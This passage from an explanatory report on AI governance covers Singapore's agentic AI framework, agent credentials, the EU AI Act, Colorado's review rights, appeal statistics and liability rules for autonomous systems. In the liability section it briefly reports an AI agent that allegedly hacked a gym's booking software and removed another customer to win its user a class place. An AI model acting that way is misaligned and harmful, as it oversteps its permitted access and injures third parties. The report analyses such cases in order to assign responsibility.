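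- They should use technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as baseline tests and a list of services it may contact.
- They should give users the information they need to use agents responsibly.

SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* says the framework affects three groups: businesses that use agents, developers and technology providers, and everyday users. The business makes most of the decisions in the framework's four parts, including the choice of task, permissions and approval points. This division is sensible because the business knows what the agent is doing in its own systems. It works less well when the business cannot inspect the agent it has bought, or when "approval" means the kind of prompt that most of Anthropic's testers accepted without noticing the danger. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance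 Framework for Agentic AI*, the Singapore government calls the framework a living document and is also preparing guidelines on testing agents.

Standards bodies have made less progress on agents. CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards, released a draft standard on quality management for the AI Act for comment in October 2025, but the full set of standards was still late when the EU adopted the delay. In the United States, the standards agency NIST published a general AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 and asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do.

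### Giving agents a traceable identity

According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, Singapore's framework calls for a robust system of identity and permissions for agents. Researchers have proposed ways to build one. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues suggested combining agent identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another.

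In a system of this kind, the council would issue its agent a digital credential that names them both and lists the agent's permissions, such as "may request references until 30 June". The agent would present the credential to the reference company, whose software would check that it was genuine and record it. If every agent also passed on the same case number, an investigator could follow the applicant's file from log to log and find where the wrong reference entered it.

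A credential can show who sent an agent, but not why the agent made a mistake. It also helps little against someone who deliberately runs an agent without one, unless other services refuse to deal with such agents. Refusing them could be reasonable for payments or medical records, but it would make anonymous use of the internet harder if every website did so. Records kept about agents could also reveal a lot about the people whose affairs they handle, so organisations need to limit who can combine those records.

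### Binding duties and voluntary guidance

Under the AI Act, the developer first checks its own compliance, but a national regulator can later demand its documents and training data, and its source code if other checks have proved insufficient. A company that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The regulator can also have a system withdrawn. Each country decides how far public bodies can be fined, so the council might face no fine. An applicant can complain to the regulator and in some cases ask the council for an explanation.

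Singapore's framework and NIST's are voluntary. Nobody checks whether a company follows them unless a customer, an insurer or another law requires it, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. Their advantage is speed. Singapore published guidance on agents while the EU was still preparing standards for older kinds of system, and it can revise that guidance without passing a law. Voluntary guidance helps companies that want to do well but is unlikely to change how others behave.

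Complying with either kind of rule does not prevent a lawsuit. The AI Act leaves other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety in place, and an applicant can sue the council for discrimination even if the developer's documents are perfect. In negligence cases, courts usually treat following a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. Some laws give compliance more weight. For example, a Texas law in force since January 2026 can give a company a defence against actions by the state's attorney general if the company discovers its own violation and substantially follows NIST's framework.

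The records can also help the person suing. A risk file that mentions lower scores for people with career breaks is evidence that the developer knew about the problem. Some lawyers may therefore advise clients to write less down, but a developer with no record of its tests would struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

### What companies tell investors

The AI Act's incident reports will go to regulators, so the public may not see them. But US securities law already requires listed companies to publish the risks a reasonable investor would consider important, including risks from AI. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these disclosures cover the harm AI systems have caused.

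They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had built or used the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare filings from before and after the event:

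| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and afterwards | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor in the next filing | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). When they had already disclosed the type of risk, they usually left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk.

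The gaps depended on who bore the harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. Discrimination was in between, with more than half of the incidents missing. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies tend to disclose a harm when it could cost them money. Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they had supplied the system, but in only 24% where they had used someone else's. An employer that buys recruitment software falls into the second group and may well regard the software's faults as the supplier's problem.

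The results are good evidence that investor disclosure is a poor way for affected people to learn about harm. They do not show that companies broke the law, because a harm can be serious for an applicant and still too small to matter to investors in Alphabet or Amazon. They also do not show that companies told nobody, because the 1.7% covers only securities filings. It excludes reports to safety regulators, such as Waymo's crash reports, and anything a company told the people it harmed.

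In another respect, the results may be too generous to companies, because the researchers counted a risk as disclosed if a filing mentioned its general type. A vague sentence about inaccurate AI could therefore cover a specific and serious failure. The share of missing incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but much of that drop may come from companies adding general warnings about AI after ChatGPT's release, which would improve the figure without helping anyone who had been harmed.

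The study leaves out most organisations that use AI. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. City councils file nothing with that regulator, and neither do many private companies that sell recruitment software. The databases also depend heavily on news coverage, so they are unlikely to include a rejected applicant who never learns that software scored her.

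Publishing safety records can change what companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. These records count accidents and violations, whereas most AI filings describe what might go wrong. Regulators could similarly publish the number and type of serious incidents for each AI system, without personal details. A council choosing recruitment software could then compare suppliers' records before buying.

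## How to build a route for complaint and appeal

Incident reports may improve software, but they do not get a rejected job applicant an interview. To change the decision, she has to learn that the employer used software, get the reasons, correct any false data, persuade a person to reconsider and, if that fails, go to an outside body.

### Five steps and their obstacles

| Step | What often blocks it | What helps |
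|---|---|---|
| Learning that the organisation used software | The refusal letter doesn't mention it | A sentence in the letter itself |
| Getting reasons | The letter is vague, or the organisation does not know how its supplier's system works | A contract that makes the supplier give reasons for each result |
| Correcting data | The person cannot see the data, or the company that supplied a false record sends it again | A copy of the data with the refusal, and a correction sent to the source |
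| Having a person reconsider | The deadline is short, or the reviewer sees only the software's score | One simple form, and a reviewer who sees the evidence |
| Going to an outside body | It is slow or expensive, or cannot change the decision | A free body with deadlines and the power to overturn |

Each step loses some people. If 60% of the remaining people with a good case get through each of the first four steps, only 13% reach the end of a review. Raising the rate at one step to 90% increases that to 19%, so an organisation that improves its review but still hides its use of software will help few people.

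The obstacles to an appeal also depend on the kind of decision. A claimant soon notices when her benefit stops, but she needs the money while she appeals. A job applicant can wait for an answer, but she may never suspect that software rejected her.

### Colorado's statute

Colorado has put most of these steps into one law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It replaces a 2024 law on AI that never took effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the new law is broader than California's rules because it applies to businesses of any size and covers software that only helps a person decide, as long as the output plays more than a trivial part and affects the outcome.

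Suppose a Denver landlord uses software to score rental applicants and rejects a woman with a low score. The landlord must give applicants clear notice before using the software. A prominent public notice near the application form is enough, so she may well have scrolled past it.

Within 30 days of the refusal, the landlord must send her a plain-language account of the decision and the software's part in it. The account must also explain her rights and how to request more information, including the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

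She can then ask for the data and have factual errors corrected. If her file contains another tenant's eviction, the landlord has to correct it. But she cannot demand that the landlord correct an opinion, a prediction or a score, so removing the eviction does not get her the flat unless someone also reconsiders the decision.

For that she needs "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and the Act sets four further conditions. The reviewer must:

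- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, such as the court record of an eviction
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it

A landlord can prove with a certificate that reviewers were trained, but would need something like a test with deliberately planted errors to show that the reviewers don't accept the AI system's output by default.

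A landlord who bought the software can explain it only if the developer has explained it first. Developers must therefore give deployers:

- a statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data that trained it, as far as they know them
- its known limitations, and when not to use it
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- any other information the deployer reasonably needs to write its accounts to the people it turns down

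Developers must also announce significant updates, and both developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years. Developers can withhold trade secrets if they tell the deployer so. The landlord only has to pass on the information the developer supplied about the software, so an uncooperative developer can leave the applicant with very little information.

### The attorney general's rules

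The Act does not expressly require the landlord to give the reasons for a refusal. A letter could describe the decision and mention that a score played a part without explaining why the applicant was refused. An August draft of the rules that implement the Act (Colorado Attorney General, 2026) would require the letter to give the main reasons specifically, and a reference to "internal standards" would not be enough. If a risk score was one of the reasons, the landlord would have to disclose the score and the data behind it.

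The office revised the draft in October and adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reported on 3 December that the rules were not yet final. Organisations should check the final text before they design their letters.

Under the adopted rules, as Staney describes them, the state presumes that a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this by showing that the decision-maker analysed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. An employer whose manager interviewed every candidate and reviewed their work could probably rebut it, but one whose manager simply hired the top name on a ranked list could not.

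Businesses objected to an earlier version of the presumption, which applied when the output matched the decision. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that it would apply even to a reviewer who had reached the same conclusion independently. The objection is fair, since a careful reviewer should usually agree with accurate software. But without some presumption, an applicant would have to prove what influenced a recruiter she has never met. The employer can record how it decided much more easily than she can find out.

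An employer or landlord must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days, without help from AI. Suppose the Denver landlord refuses the applicant on 4 January, sends the account on 3 February and receives her request the same day. The review could end as late as 20 March and still meet the deadline. That is 75 days after the refusal, and someone else will almost certainly be living in the flat by then. A landlord who wants the review to matter would have to send the account immediately and hold the flat for a few days.

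### What the Act leaves out

The landlord has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed factors for judging this, including the harm to the person, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the size of the organisation. The organisation would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. A review would be presumed reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing.

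Two examples in the draft show how much a review could vary. In the first, a tenant loses her lease because the software counted rule violations but did not have the result of an investigation that had cleared her. The reviewer has to consider her evidence because the software never had it. In the second, a store refuses a shopper a credit card, and the reviewer only has to check that the software worked and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold. The second example is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, under which a reviewer considers primary evidence.

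If the landlord ignores her request, the applicant cannot sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give an organisation 60 days to cure a violation if a cure seems possible and the violation was neither knowing nor repeated. The Act does not define a cure, so it is unclear whether a landlord that starts offering reviews must also offer them to applicants it has already rejected.

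The case for this arrangement is that private lawsuits might concentrate on technical defects in notices, and that a 60-day deadline can get a problem fixed faster than a court can. But the arrangement depends on an office that is willing and able to act. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the Act's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw quotes the department's plan to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which are unlikely to include a single ignored request.

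Enforcement may not begin on time either. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and both Staney and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, report that enforcement is on hold. According to Staney, the court's order lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. The privacy group EPIC made the opposite complaint to the Chamber's, testifying in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

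The Act also has large exemptions. Most of it does not apply to hospitals and health plans covered by federal medical privacy law, except when they make decisions about jobs. Insurers subject to an existing Colorado law on algorithms count as complying with the Act in their insurance business. A separate law on AI in health insurance coverage decisions, HB 26-1139, takes effect on the same day as the Act, according to the National Law Review.

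Activities involving fraud-prevention technology are exempt too. If a benefit agency's software stopped a payment on suspicion of fraud, the agency could argue that the claimant had no right to an explanation or a review, although wrongly accusing someone of fraud is one of the worst mistakes such software can make. There is also some doubt whether the Act binds agencies, because it covers public benefits but defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado".

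### Dividing fault in discrimination cases

The applicant can still sue for discrimination under Colorado's existing laws, and the Act makes the landlord and the developer each liable in proportion to their fault. If a court awards her $100,000 and finds the landlord 70% at fault, the landlord owes $70,000 and the developer $30,000. The Act does not create joint and several liability, which would let her collect the whole amount from either of them. Unless another law allows that, she may lose the developer's $30,000 share if the developer is bankrupt.

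The developer is liable only if the landlord used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If the landlord bought a program for scheduling repairs and used it to reject tenants, the landlord would be responsible for that choice.

Without a further rule, a powerful developer could avoid its share of liability by refusing to sell unless landlords promised to pay for any discrimination the developer caused. The Act voids such clauses, whichever company they protect, so each company pays for its own discrimination and has a reason to test for it. A developer that has supplied the required documents can still enforce a clause about uses it never intended, and both companies can buy insurance.

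### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers. The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

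The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to give her a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her an algorithm or a complicated formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. SCHUFA, which withheld its weights from OQ on this ground, could no longer make that decision itself.

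An organisation can try to avoid Article 15 by arguing that a human made the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem because it applies even if a person makes the final choice, provided the deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit. Anyone significantly harmed by the decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

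It is less clear when people can use Article 86. The EU did not postpone the article, so it seems to have taken effect on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027. A rejected applicant who wants an explanation now should also rely on the GDPR if she can.

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a national regulator about a suspected breach. The regulator must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the person to a ruling on her own case. If she complains under the GDPR, however, the data protection authority has to handle the complaint, and she can go to court if she hears nothing within three months.

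### What a useful explanation contains

An explanation should help the person decide whether to accept the result, correct a fact, challenge the rule, or change something and apply again. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's rules, argues that people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. A list such as "credit history, income, rental history" does not let them do either. The applicant needs to know that her file shows an eviction in 2023, where the record came from and how much it counted against her.

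One popular method is a counterfactual explanation, which tells people what would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without revealing the model. A program searches for the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced the result they wanted.

Suppose a lender requires a score of 560 and calculates it as

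400 + 4 × income (in thousands of euros) + 20 × years at current address − 60 × missed payments.

An applicant earns €30,000, has lived at her address for two years and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 400 + 120 + 40 − 60 = 500, which is 60 points short. The lender could truthfully tell her any of the following:

- With an income of €45,000, you would have got the loan.
- With five years at your address, you would have got the loan.
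- With no missed payment, you would have got the loan.

If a lender counts a missed payment that belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant can discover the mistake only if the explanation mentions that payment. Telling her that she would need to earn €15,000 more is correct but leaves the error in place. Organisations should therefore provide the data as well as counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the decision. They should give several counterfactuals rather than one.

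Counterfactuals can also be poor advice. If she moves to another city for a job that pays €45,000, her years at her address fall to zero and her score is only 520. The lender may change its formula before she applies again. Counterfactuals are calculated from the existing formula, so they do not show whether counting years at an address is fair to people who have recently arrived in the country. To challenge the formula's fairness, she would need results for whole groups of applicants.

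Crenshaw argues that scores should not be disclosed because people could use them to reverse-engineer a model and commit fraud. This is a serious concern for software that detects fraud, but a weaker reason to hide a tenant's score from her, because a landlord can check her income and rental history against documents.

### How existing appeal systems perform

American health insurance has some of the best figures on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private and mainly for people over 65, often require approval before treatment. According to the health research organisation KFF, these insurers fully or partly refused about 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions they reconsidered. Appeals therefore changed only about 9% of all refusals.

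Appeals were even rarer in plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, where patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers upheld 56% of those denials on appeal. Neither set of figures separates decisions by AI from those by people or simpler software. A reversal does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because a doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal.

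The EU's Digital Services Act created a newer system for disputes with online platforms. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give reasons, and it cannot leave complaints entirely to software. The user can then take the dispute, usually at little or no cost, to an independent body certified by a national regulator. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

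That is a tiny number of disputes for platforms that make millions of such decisions. The 52% is also hard to interpret, because one of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, decides for the user by default if the platform does not send it the disputed content. Some users therefore win without anyone judging whether the platform was right. The bodies' decisions are not binding, so a platform can refuse to restore a post even after losing.

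### What a success rate shows

Suppose a benefit agency refuses 10,000 claims, of which 1,500 should have succeeded. Only 200 people appeal, and 120 of them win. Assume that the appeal decisions are all correct.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,500 | 15% of refusals |
| Appeals | 200 | 2% of refusals |
| Successful appeals | 120 | 60% of appeals |
| Wrong refusals that appeals correct | 120 | 8% of wrong refusals |
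| Wrong refusals that remain | 1,380 | 92% of wrong refusals |

The appeal figures are compatible with almost any error rate. The agency reversed 120 of its 10,000 decisions, so the error rate would be 1.2% if nobody who failed to appeal had a good case, and 99.2% if all of them did. The real rate is 15%. A critic might therefore be misled by the 60% success rate of appeals into thinking that most refusals are wrong, and the agency might be misled by the 1.2% reversal rate into thinking that very few are.

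The success rate of appeals is misleading because the people who appeal are unusual. They may have stronger cases, more free time or help from an adviser. In this example, 60% of the people who appealed were right, compared with about 14% of those who did not.

A better appeal system can have a lower success rate. If the agency puts a simple form in every refusal letter, 1,000 people might appeal and 400 might win. The success rate falls from 60% to 40%, but the share of wrong refusals that the agency corrects rises from 8% to 27%. A manager with a target success rate would have a reason to remove the form.

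### Remedies that need no complaint

To estimate its error rate, the agency has to check decisions nobody has challenged. It could draw 400 refusals at random and have experienced officials decide them again without seeing the original result. If they find 60 wrong refusals, the estimated error rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 19%. The agency can correct those 60 cases, but the main benefit is learning what went wrong and for whom. If the errors are concentrated among self-employed claimants, for example, it should take a larger sample of that group.

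Successful appeals can also help the agency find other people with the same problem. Suppose 70 of the 120 successful appeals arose because the software misreads payslips from weekly-paid jobs. The agency searches its records, finds 900 other refusals that relied on such payslips and reopens them all. If 630 of these were wrong, the agency has now corrected 750 of the 1,500 wrong refusals, and those 630 people did not have to appeal. At €15 each, the 900 reviews cost €13,500.

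HMRC could restore some Child Benefit payments automatically because it had a second source of data, employment records. An agency without a second source would have to ask people for evidence, and some would not reply. It should then accept a single document as sufficient evidence, or reopen the case by telephone, so that claimants do not have to start again.

To reopen cases automatically, the agency must have records that let it find every decision that used a particular version of the software, a particular data source or a particular rule. Officials who decide appeals must also record why the original decision was wrong, because the people who maintain the software cannot learn what went wrong from "appeal allowed" alone. Colorado's three-year record-keeping rule could make such a search possible, but SB 26-189 does not require anyone to conduct one.

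The agency should limit the exercise to people it refused, and promise that reopening a case cannot leave them worse off. Otherwise some people would not respond for fear of losing another benefit. After correcting the payslip cases, the agency should check a new random sample of refusals. If many are still wrong, the software has other faults that the successful appeals did not reveal.

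## Who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm

An appeal can restore a stopped payment, but it cannot undo an eviction, and a cyclist hit by a driverless car has no decision to appeal. People harmed in these ways need compensation, and courts usually decide who pays by looking for a person or company at fault. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns for itself, there may be no such person or company.

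### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. The argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for it while it works as described, and the manufacturer answers for its flaws. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
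3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in response to surroundings its maker never saw. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict a particular act.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine well enough to prevent mistakes, because it works too fast, has more information than the supervisor, or serves places that have no experts.
5. People will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

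Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a growing class of machine actions. In one example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

The usual reply is that someone always chose to build the machine, deploy it or rely on it. The robot's manufacturer chose to let it try out new ways of walking in homes with children, and could have limited its speed, even though it did not choose the gallop. In another of Matthias's examples, the programmer of a program that looks for lung cancer deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. That was probably right, but it was still a decision about which patients would suffer from the program's mistakes.

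Matthias also argues that statistics cannot close the responsibility gap, since knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will. That is true, but a company that expects a few failures in every hundred can set aside money for compensation without knowing which customers will be affected.

However, this reply shows only that people contributed to the harm, not that any of them did wrong. If a company tests a system thoroughly and reasonably decides to release it, perhaps nobody there deserves blame for a rare accident. Unlike Matthias's machines, most current language models do not keep learning during use, but their developers still cannot predict everything they will do.

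### Blame and the duty to pay

A person can have a duty to pay without deserving blame. Blame is a judgement that someone acted badly, and it can end a career, so blaming people who took every reasonable care is unfair. A duty to pay only moves a loss from the victim to someone else. An employer has to pay when its driver carelessly injures a pedestrian, even if it chose and trained the driver well. Britain's rule for self-driving cars makes the insurer pay first, although it has done nothing wrong.

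Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but notes that when nobody is at fault, society can spread the cost through insurance and taxes. The injured child's family can therefore receive compensation even if philosophers never agree on who is to blame.

Compensation solves only part of the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps: there may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain their part in the harm to those affected, no official who can answer to the public, and no engineer who feels a duty to prevent the next accident.

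### How California bars one excuse

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", which is a version of the responsibility gap argument.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a minor case from Australia that shows what the section would change. A user wanted a place in a fully booked gym class and left the job to an AI agent, which allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer. Suppose this had happened in California and she sued both the user and the agent's developer. Neither could argue that they owed her nothing because the agent had acted by itself. But they could still argue about:

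- causation, for example that the gym had already cancelled her booking
- foreseeability, for example that no user would expect a request for a gym class to lead to hacking
- other people's fault, for example that the booking company had ignored a known security problem

The section bars a developer from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but the developer may argue that the act was unforeseeable, using evidence that no reasonable developer would have expected it. These arguments are similar, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them. The customer would still need a legal ground for her claim, such as carelessness, because the section does not create a new duty to pay.

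AB 316 will probably have a modest effect, because a machine has no legal personality and blaming it was never a very promising defence. The main benefit is that courts need not spend time deciding how independent the machine was.

### Five rules and the best case for each

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The best argument for this rule is that it rewards care. A developer that tests and monitors its system properly owes nothing for the accidents that remain, so it can afford to offer useful products. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges consider AI socially useful. Calo thinks negligence liability can still lead to better testing, as it has in computer security.

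Negligence works best when there are accepted standards of care, and those for AI are still developing. Hawthorne raises a deeper problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. If reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to other people, some victims will have nobody they can successfully sue.

Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has drafted a model state law that would apply this rule to catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The best argument for the rule is that the developer creates the risk, profits from it and knows most about how to reduce it, so it should bear the cost. The institute argues that developers would then make models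 safe before releasing them. Its bill would also void contracts that make other companies cover a developer's liability.

Product liability is a middle course in which the manufacturer pays without proof of carelessness, but the victim usually has to show that the product was defective. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else substantially and unforeseeably alters the model. Courts would judge whether a model was defective partly by its testing, its security and the means people had to control it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also covers software. One difficulty is that an AI system may change after its sale. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* gives the example of a chatbot that was safe at launch but became harmful after taking in new data.

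A third rule would treat the deployer like an employer. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs their staff commit at work, even if they were not careless themselves. The best case for applying this to AI is that the deployer chose the task and gains from the work, and the victim can usually identify the deployer. If a delivery company's agent cancels someone's order, that person knows the company's name but may not know who built the model.

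An employer is liable for an employee's act only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and an AI system has no legal duties to break. A court could ask whether the same act would have been wrongful if a human had done it. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that this comparison may hide important differences between AI systems and people, and argues for giving the agents legal duties. The company would still pay if an agent broke them. The comparison with a human is easier for courts to start using, but it will be hard to apply to mistakes no person would make.

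Compulsory insurance and compensation funds are meant to ensure that money is available to compensate victims. Insurance lets a small company pay a large claim. A fund can also help when nobody can identify the agent's owner, as some countries' funds do for victims of hit-and-run drivers. But if every developer pays the same levy into the fund, careful developers pay as much as careless ones.

Finally, the law could give the AI system itself legal personality, so that it could own money and people could sue it. The best argument for this is that companies already have legal personality although they are not human, and a victim could bring one claim without first finding out which of several businesses was responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a special legal status for the most advanced robots. But an AI system has only the money someone gives it, and a developer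 could give it very little. If the law required the developer to give it enough to pay claims, the result would be much like compulsory insurance.

### How the rules affect a developer's choices

Suppose that an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a €10 million loss, and that a €40,000 precaution would reduce the chance to 0.4%. The precaution cuts the expected loss from €100,000 to €40,000. It prevents €60,000 of expected harm for €40,000, so a developer that omits it is negligent. (American courts often use this comparison, which the judge Learned Hand put into a formula in 1947.)

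| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | €100,000 | €40,000 |
| Cost of the precaution | €0 | €40,000 |
| Total cost to society | €100,000 | €80,000 |
| Developer's cost under negligence | €100,000 | €40,000 |
| Developer's cost under strict liability | €100,000 | €80,000 |
| Victims' unpaid loss under negligence | €0 | €40,000 |
| Victims' unpaid loss under strict liability | €0 | €0 |

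A developer that can pay its debts will take the precaution under either negligence or strict liability, because doing so saves it money. The victims bear the remaining €40,000 under negligence, because the developer was careful, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

The rules can also lead to different levels of autonomy. Suppose letting the agent act without approval would earn the developer an extra €30,000 a year, after paying for every reasonable precaution, but would create the €40,000 expected loss. Under negligence, the developer would remove the approval step and keep the €30,000 while strangers bore the loss, leaving society €10,000 worse off. Under strict liability, removing the step would lose the developer €10,000, so it would keep the step. If the extra autonomy earned €50,000, the developer would remove the step under strict liability too, and would compensate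 the victims.

In theory, negligence could also deter the extra autonomy. A court could treat human approval as a precaution that costs €30,000 and prevents €40,000 of harm, and find the developer negligent for removing it. But courts usually examine how carefully a company carried out an activity, not whether it should have done less of it. The court would also need to know how much the autonomy earned, which mainly the developer knows. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need this information, because the developer itself weighs the earnings against the harm.

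These results assume that the developer can pay. A firm with only €2 million in assets cannot lose more than that. Under strict liability, its expected payments are €20,000 without the precaution and €8,000 with it. The precaution costs €40,000 and saves the firm only €12,000, so the firm has no financial reason to take it. If the accident happens, the victims recover at most a fifth of their loss.

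The precaution is worth taking under strict liability only if a firm has about €6.7 million or more in assets, whereas €4 million is enough under negligence because a careful firm owes nothing. Strict liability can therefore give a medium-sized firm less reason to take the precaution than negligence does. An AI system with legal personality and €100,000 in its account would have even less reason, since the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only €600.

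Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the firm must insure the whole €10 million, a fair premium before administrative costs is €100,000 without the precaution and €40,000 with it, so spending €40,000 on the precaution saves the firm €60,000. This works only if the insurer can check that the firm has taken the precaution. The cover must also be high enough. With €4 million of compulsory cover and €2 million of its own at risk, the firm would save only €36,000 in total, less than the precaution costs.

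### Objections to strict liability

Companies often object that strict liability would discourage innovation. In the example, deterring the extra autonomy was a good result because the autonomy was worth less than the harm it caused. But suppose it also gave €25,000 of benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, such as pedestrians who are safer when cars drive themselves. The total benefit would then be €55,000, more than the €40,000 risk, but strict liability would still deter the developer.

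Strict liability for AI systems can also lead companies to keep human workers who are more dangerous than the machine. Suppose a company's human staff cause €60,000 of expected harm, but the company pays for only €20,000 of it because the rest involves no provable carelessness. An AI agent doing the same job would cause €40,000, and the company would have to pay for all of it. If the two cost the same to run, the company will keep the humans. This is a serious objection in fields such as driving, where Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A legislature could answer it by applying the same rule to humans and machines that do the same job.

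Under strict liability, victims must still prove what caused the harm. Suppose they could trace only half of the losses to the developer. Its expected payments would fall to €50,000 without the precaution and €20,000 with it. Taking the precaution would then save only €30,000, so even a rich developer would omit it. Better records of what agents do would make strict liability more effective and fairer.

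Some losses may also be too large or too closely connected to insure. An insurer that covers 1,000 independent risks like this one, each with the precaution, should expect about four claims a year, costing €40 million in total. If all 1,000 customers use the same model, one fault could affect all of them at once. The average cost would still be €40 million a year, but the insurer might have to pay €10 billion in a single year, once in 250 years. A private insurer might refuse to cover these customers or limit their cover.

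US law covers nuclear accidents through private insurance and a pool to which all reactor operators contribute, and it caps the operators' total liability. AI developers could have a similar arrangement, though a cap would move the largest losses back to victims or taxpayers. No court award could deter a company from risking losses that large, because it would go bankrupt long before it finished paying, so regulators have to prevent these accidents.

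The case for strict liability is strongest when an agent harms strangers, who did not choose the risk and cannot protect themselves by contract, and when the company has enough money or insurance to pay. For a business customer that knowingly buys an experimental tool, negligence law and a clear contract may be enough.

### When an agent enters someone else's system

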